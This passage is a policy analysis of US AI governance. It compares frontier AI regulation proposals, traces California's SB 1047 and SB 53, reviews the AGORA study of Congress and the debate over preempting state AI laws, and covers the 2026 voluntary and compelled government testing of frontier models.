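| Zero Trust AI Governance (2023) | AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups | Harms from AI and the industry's incentives | Existing laws, independent audits |
| Frontier AI Regulation (2023) | 24 scholars | Severe risks to public safety | Safety standards, licenses |
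| SB 1047 (2024) | California state senators | Critical harms, such as mass casualties | Shutdown capability, audits, civil liability |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks (2024) | Four US senators | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Federal oversight body, licenses |

In this method, an assumption is something that must be true for a proposal to work. The authors find assumptions by comparing the answers to their questions. For example, SB 1047 gave developers of large AI models part of the job of governing them, which included ensuring that they could fully shut a model down. The bill was therefore the only one of the five proposals to assume that a complete shutdown is possible. Once the assumption is explicit, a legislator can investigate it, perhaps by asking developers how quickly they could stop every copy they run and what they could do about a stolen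 one.

Many of the assumptions appear in several proposals. Four of the five need government staff who can handle technical work such as setting standards, and four need outside auditors with enough capacity and access to examine AI systems. All five depend on frameworks or standards for managing risk, and on ways for developers, users and government to share information.

The proposals overlap less on techniques for reducing risk. Watermarking AI output, preventing model theft, tracing harms to their source and monitoring the use of computing power each appear in only two or three proposals, while identifying risks before they cause harm appears in four. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus on which techniques work best.

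That conclusion may overstate the disagreement. As the authors note, a proposal may omit a technique without rejecting it, and the US senators' framework is much shorter than the others. The categories also differ in breadth. Almost anyone can support "risk management frameworks or standards", whereas watermarking is one specific method, so broader wording may explain some of the greater agreement on processes.

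The authors endorse none of the five proposals. They advise working on what several of the proposals need, such as better ways of sharing information, which would help whichever one a government adopts. They also say that the five are not a representative sample, because OpenAI does not speak for the whole industry and the set includes few views from outside the United States.

### What happened in California

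The report was drafted before California passed SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, he accepted that the risks were real but stressed the difficulty of making policy with limited evidence. SB 53 was narrower. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

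New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws as well. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. At least three of the five proposals had called for each of these, which gives some support to the authors' expectation that shared assumptions would outlast the details of any one plan.

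The assumption about auditors has held up less well. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticized the law for having no robust requirement for outside verification and warned that the state might enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, called it a critical first step but said that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

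Four of the five proposals relied on a supply of capable auditors that California was still trying to build in late 2026. The state's new auditing laws are part of that effort. The governor's office calls them the first such standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Companies can use a registry to see which auditors are available, but finding and training enough people who can examine a frontier model will probably take longer.

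## Commentary on NIST, federal testing and US AI law

In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Rathinam (2025) found that Congress had enacted many provisions on AI, but that very few of them imposed requirements on AI systems or the companies that build them. They therefore found Congress's reputation for doing almost nothing about AI, while California and other states were passing laws for AI developers, to be about half right.

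Narayanan wrote both parts of the analysis with Sonali Subbu Rathinam. CSET dates them July 23 and July 29, 2025, although Narayanan's staff page lists the second under October.

### What Congress enacted

AGORA (AI Governance and Regulatory Archive) covers laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that such documents were appearing rapidly while people lacked shared concepts for describing them. AGORA's creators work at Purdue University and at CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, which published the analysis of Congress.

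Each AGORA document is either a whole law or a distinct part of a longer one that deals with AI. The 147 documents from January 2020 to March 2025 come from only about two dozen laws, although the analysis sometimes calls the documents themselves laws. National Defense Authorization Acts, which Congress passes once a year to authorize military spending, account for 111 of the documents. The other 36 come from 19 laws on subjects as varied as energy conservation and airport operations.

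AGORA's annotators label each document with five types of codes. Narayanan and Rathinam analyzed four of these types and left out incentives for compliance, which the documents rarely addressed.

| Type of code | What it records | Most common in the 147 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain | The area in which people use the AI | Military and public safety |
| Governance strategy | The approach a document takes to an issue | Studies, government support, evaluations, writing further guidance, convening people |
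| Risk-related concept | A characteristic that makes a system more or less risky | Security, reliability, safety |
| Harm | A real-world consequence of a risk | Harm to health or safety, to rights or liberties, and to infrastructure |

One document, for example, required the National Security Agency to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The document is coded for a governance strategy, creating a new institution, and also for security, because the center must write guidance on countering attacks against AI.

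Performance requirements, pilot projects and new institutions like this one were rare. About twice as many documents addressed risks as addressed harms, but strategies such as convening people or supporting research appeared in more documents than either. Narayanan and Rathinam conclude that Congress is in the early days of governing AI. They also suggest that it may care more about harnessing the technology than about its downsides.

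The second conclusion is weaker than the first. Nearly every provision will use some strategy, because it has to do something, but it can easily deal with a risk without naming it. A shortage of risk codes may therefore reflect how Congress drafts laws as much as its priorities. As the authors point out, security probably tops the list of risks because most of the documents come from military laws.

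Counting also gives every document the same weight. The National Security Agency's center counts once, and so does a program of grants for teaching high school cadets, in which AI is one of twelve named subjects. The codes can be broad too. The authors' example of a conformity assessment is an order to the Defense Department to reform how it decides what equipment it needs, partly by finding a quick way to validate commercial products. That is much broader than testing a particular AI system, so the frequent appearance of evaluations in the dataset doesn't mean that Congress has ordered much testing. The authors suggest that lawmakers may be cautious about requiring narrower tests while the science of evaluation is so new.

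The counts also don't measure what any provision achieved. A defense act may authorize a program that never receives money, and an agency may write a required report that nobody uses. The dataset also leaves out older laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as general bans on discrimination in hiring. The finding that performance requirements are scarce holds despite these problems. Whatever the exact counts, Congress had plainly not written a general set of rules for AI developers by March 2025.

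Much of the detail was left to agencies such as NIST, and CSET has tried to influence it, including by commenting on the second draft of the AI RMF. CSET credits its February 2024 response on President Biden's order to its Assessment and CyberAI teams, so the response represents their shared position and not necessarily Narayanan's own.

### Whether states should stop regulating AI

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state regulation of AI, which means using federal law to override or block state law on the same matter. According to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed both the House and Senate plans, the House version was a direct ten-year ban on state AI regulation, while the Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on June 5, attached conditions to federal funding. Under the Senate version, a state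 could keep its AI laws but might lose federal money.

In *The Hill* on June 19, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Narayanan opposed the Senate plan to block state AI rules for ten years. They argued that it would undermine efforts to strengthen American AI innovation and national security, according to CSET's summary of *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power* (2025). The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July. By November the White House wanted to revive it, as the columnist Lee (2025) complained in *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake*.

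Supporters of preemption also appeal to innovation and national strength, but they think state laws are the threat. A company usually builds one model for the whole country. If Colorado requires a change to the model, people in Ohio may get the changed version even though they had no vote on the law. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* defends on these grounds a ban on state and local rules about how AI models are designed and perform. Its author considers the ban consistent with federalism because trade between states is a national matter.

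Castro (2025), in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, adds that a growing patchwork of state laws fragments the American market and weakens the United States in its competition with other countries. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, the policy analyst Thierer supported this view by citing Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's. Polis said Colorado's law would create "a complex compliance regime" for everyone who develops or deploys AI.

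These are good reasons to have one set of rules instead of fifty, but weaker reasons to remove the state rules before a national set exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the 2025 proposals would leave a "regulatory vacuum" because they would remove state laws without offering federal alternatives. Narayanan and Rathinam did not present the AGORA counts as an argument about preemption, but the counts support that objection, because a company freed from state law would have found few federal performance requirements in its place.

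A supporter could reply that the vacuum is acceptable because general laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination would still apply, and a bad AI law may be worse than none. That argument depends largely on how well those general laws deal with AI, which can't be judged from the size of the patchwork or the number of federal provisions.

### The White House tries again

In December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* describes the order as the administration's attempt to do what it could in the short term to discourage state rules. Trump said it was needed to check "the most onerous and excessive laws" until a national standard existed. Castro considered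 this prudent as long as Congress failed to act.

In *The National Interest* on January 29, 2026, Venkatram, Narayanan and Ji examined the legal, political and governance challenges of using Trump's executive order to limit state AI regulation, according to CSET's *The Complicated Politics of Trump’s New AI Executive Order* (2026).

The order also directed two presidential advisers to prepare legislation for Congress. The result was the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of nonbinding recommendations that the White House released on March 20, 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* reviews these recommendations. Narayanan's staff page lists it among her work.

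Under the framework, states could still enforce laws of general applicability and zoning laws. They would have to stay out of three areas:

- the development of AI
- the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it
- the liability of developers when other people use their models to break the law

The CSET researchers think these categories are too broad to be clear, particularly the one about lawful activity. For example, ranking job applicants by hand is lawful, so the framework might block a state law requiring employers to check ranking software for bias before using it. The state could still sue under a general discrimination law, but only after the discrimination had occurred. They also ask whether that category would prevent states from requiring AI systems to refuse harmful requests, since other technologies face no such rule.

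Their main objection is that the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which presumably leaves the job to the federal government, without saying when or how Congress should do it. Because the administration prefers light regulation, the researchers infer that it would like Congress to ban state action in these areas and then decline to act itself. This responds directly to the patchwork argument, since supporters such as Castro want a coherent national framework and a ban alone would create uniformity without providing one. But the inference is about the administration's intentions, and Congress could still pair a ban with federal rules.

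Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the earlier moratorium, released a draft bill two days before the framework. It would override state AI laws only where they conflicted with its protections. It would also require AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm, which the White House did not propose. Her draft addresses the worry about a regulatory vacuum fairly well, because it would override a state rule only where a federal one replaced it. It is less useful to a company that wants a single set of rules, since states could keep adding requirements on anything the bill did not cover.

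CSET's researchers thought Congress was unlikely to pass the framework unchanged. They expected members of both parties to oppose preemption, and some states to bring constitutional challenges if the framework passed. They also predicted that other states might stop enforcing their AI laws. California, however, passed new laws on AI auditing six months later.

### What the rules are for

Narayanan and Matthias Oschinski, a senior fellow at CSET, wrote about the wider debate over innovation and regulation in *Newsweek* on April 20, 2026. Their central question, according to CSET's *Stop Asking Whether to Regulate AI* (2026), is what innovation is for and who benefits from it. In the print version, *The Benefits of a Guiding Hand*, Oschinski and Narayanan (2026) describe innovation as a means whose value depends on its results. They say almost everyone wants higher living standards, lasting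 growth and a fair share of the gains for workers.

Oschinski and Narayanan give the example of a company that could use the same language model in two ways. It could automate customer service, cut jobs and send the savings to shareholders. Or it could give its staff a tool that handles routine questions, so they can spend their time on the difficult ones. They say the second use improves both the jobs and the service. They see the choice as urgent because inequality has risen for four decades while labor's share of income has fallen, and because design decisions made now will be hard to reverse.

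The example makes a good case that the technology doesn't dictate how a company uses it, but it is less help in deciding what a government should do. A company that picks the first option probably does so because it is cheaper, and a rule strong enough to change its mind would cost someone, perhaps customers who would otherwise have paid less. People who agree that workers should share in the gains can still disagree about how much to give up for that. Supporters of preemption could accept the whole argument and still say that Congress, rather than fifty states, should decide what AI is for.

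### Testing frontier models before release

CSET's analysis of the March framework noted that frontier AI risks were not a major focus. Giving those risks low priority became harder to defend after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find hidden weaknesses in real software and exploit them on its own. Government officials began to discuss much stronger controls. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the administration also considered making companies share models before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas.

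The government settled for voluntary testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let it evaluate unreleased models for cybersecurity and national security risks, according to CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit "covered frontier models" for a cybersecurity review. They would give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Matthew Ferren, a council expert, called the order a good start but wanted more robust policy.

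Ten days later, on June 12, the government also used compulsion, issuing an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Export controls normally limit which technology can go abroad, but Anthropic responded by revoking access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the directive rare.

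OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came next. Citing security concerns, the administration asked the company to stagger the release and to have access approved one customer at a time, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI agreed to a limited release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he wanted a more sustainable approach. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the Fable 5 directive alone does not explain OpenAI's cooperation. But any developer that received a voluntary request after June 12 knew what the government could do to a model it objected to.

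By September, Altman was happier, calling the voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, where the company's own rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release. Altman's approval suggests that the process had become easier for developers to accept, but it is little evidence of how strict the review was.

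Narayanan commented on these decisions for a TechCrunch article of July 9. CSET says the article is about the lack of transparency in how the government evaluates advanced models and approves their public release, with OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable as examples. She had worked on a similar problem in *Repurposing the Wheel*, where she and her co-authors asked federal agencies to decide in advance what would make them recall or shut down an AI system. If the government had published such criteria before June, Anthropic could have checked Fable 5 against them, and outsiders could have judged whether the directive was consistent with the treatment of GPT-5.6.

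Third Way, a think tank, calls the handling of these releases "opaque and ad hoc". It wants vetting to be mandatory, and models that fail to be barred from public release. It also argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic safety assessments. A legal requirement would stop companies from withdrawing from testing, but it would not give CAISI the staff it lacks or determine which tests to run. CAISI would still need a defensible threshold for failure, and the methods for measuring AI risk are not yet settled.

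The public also lost one way of checking CAISI's work in June, when the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessment reports, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article compares CAISI unfavorably with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. Without CAISI's reports, outsiders can't tell whether its testing was weaker or it found problems and reported them privately.

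There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this work secret. A full account of how a model broke into a piece of software could help attackers do the same, especially before the weakness is fixed. The case for keeping CAISI's decision rules secret is much weaker. CAISI could publish the abilities it tests for, and the results that would lead it to object to a release, without explaining how to carry out an attack.
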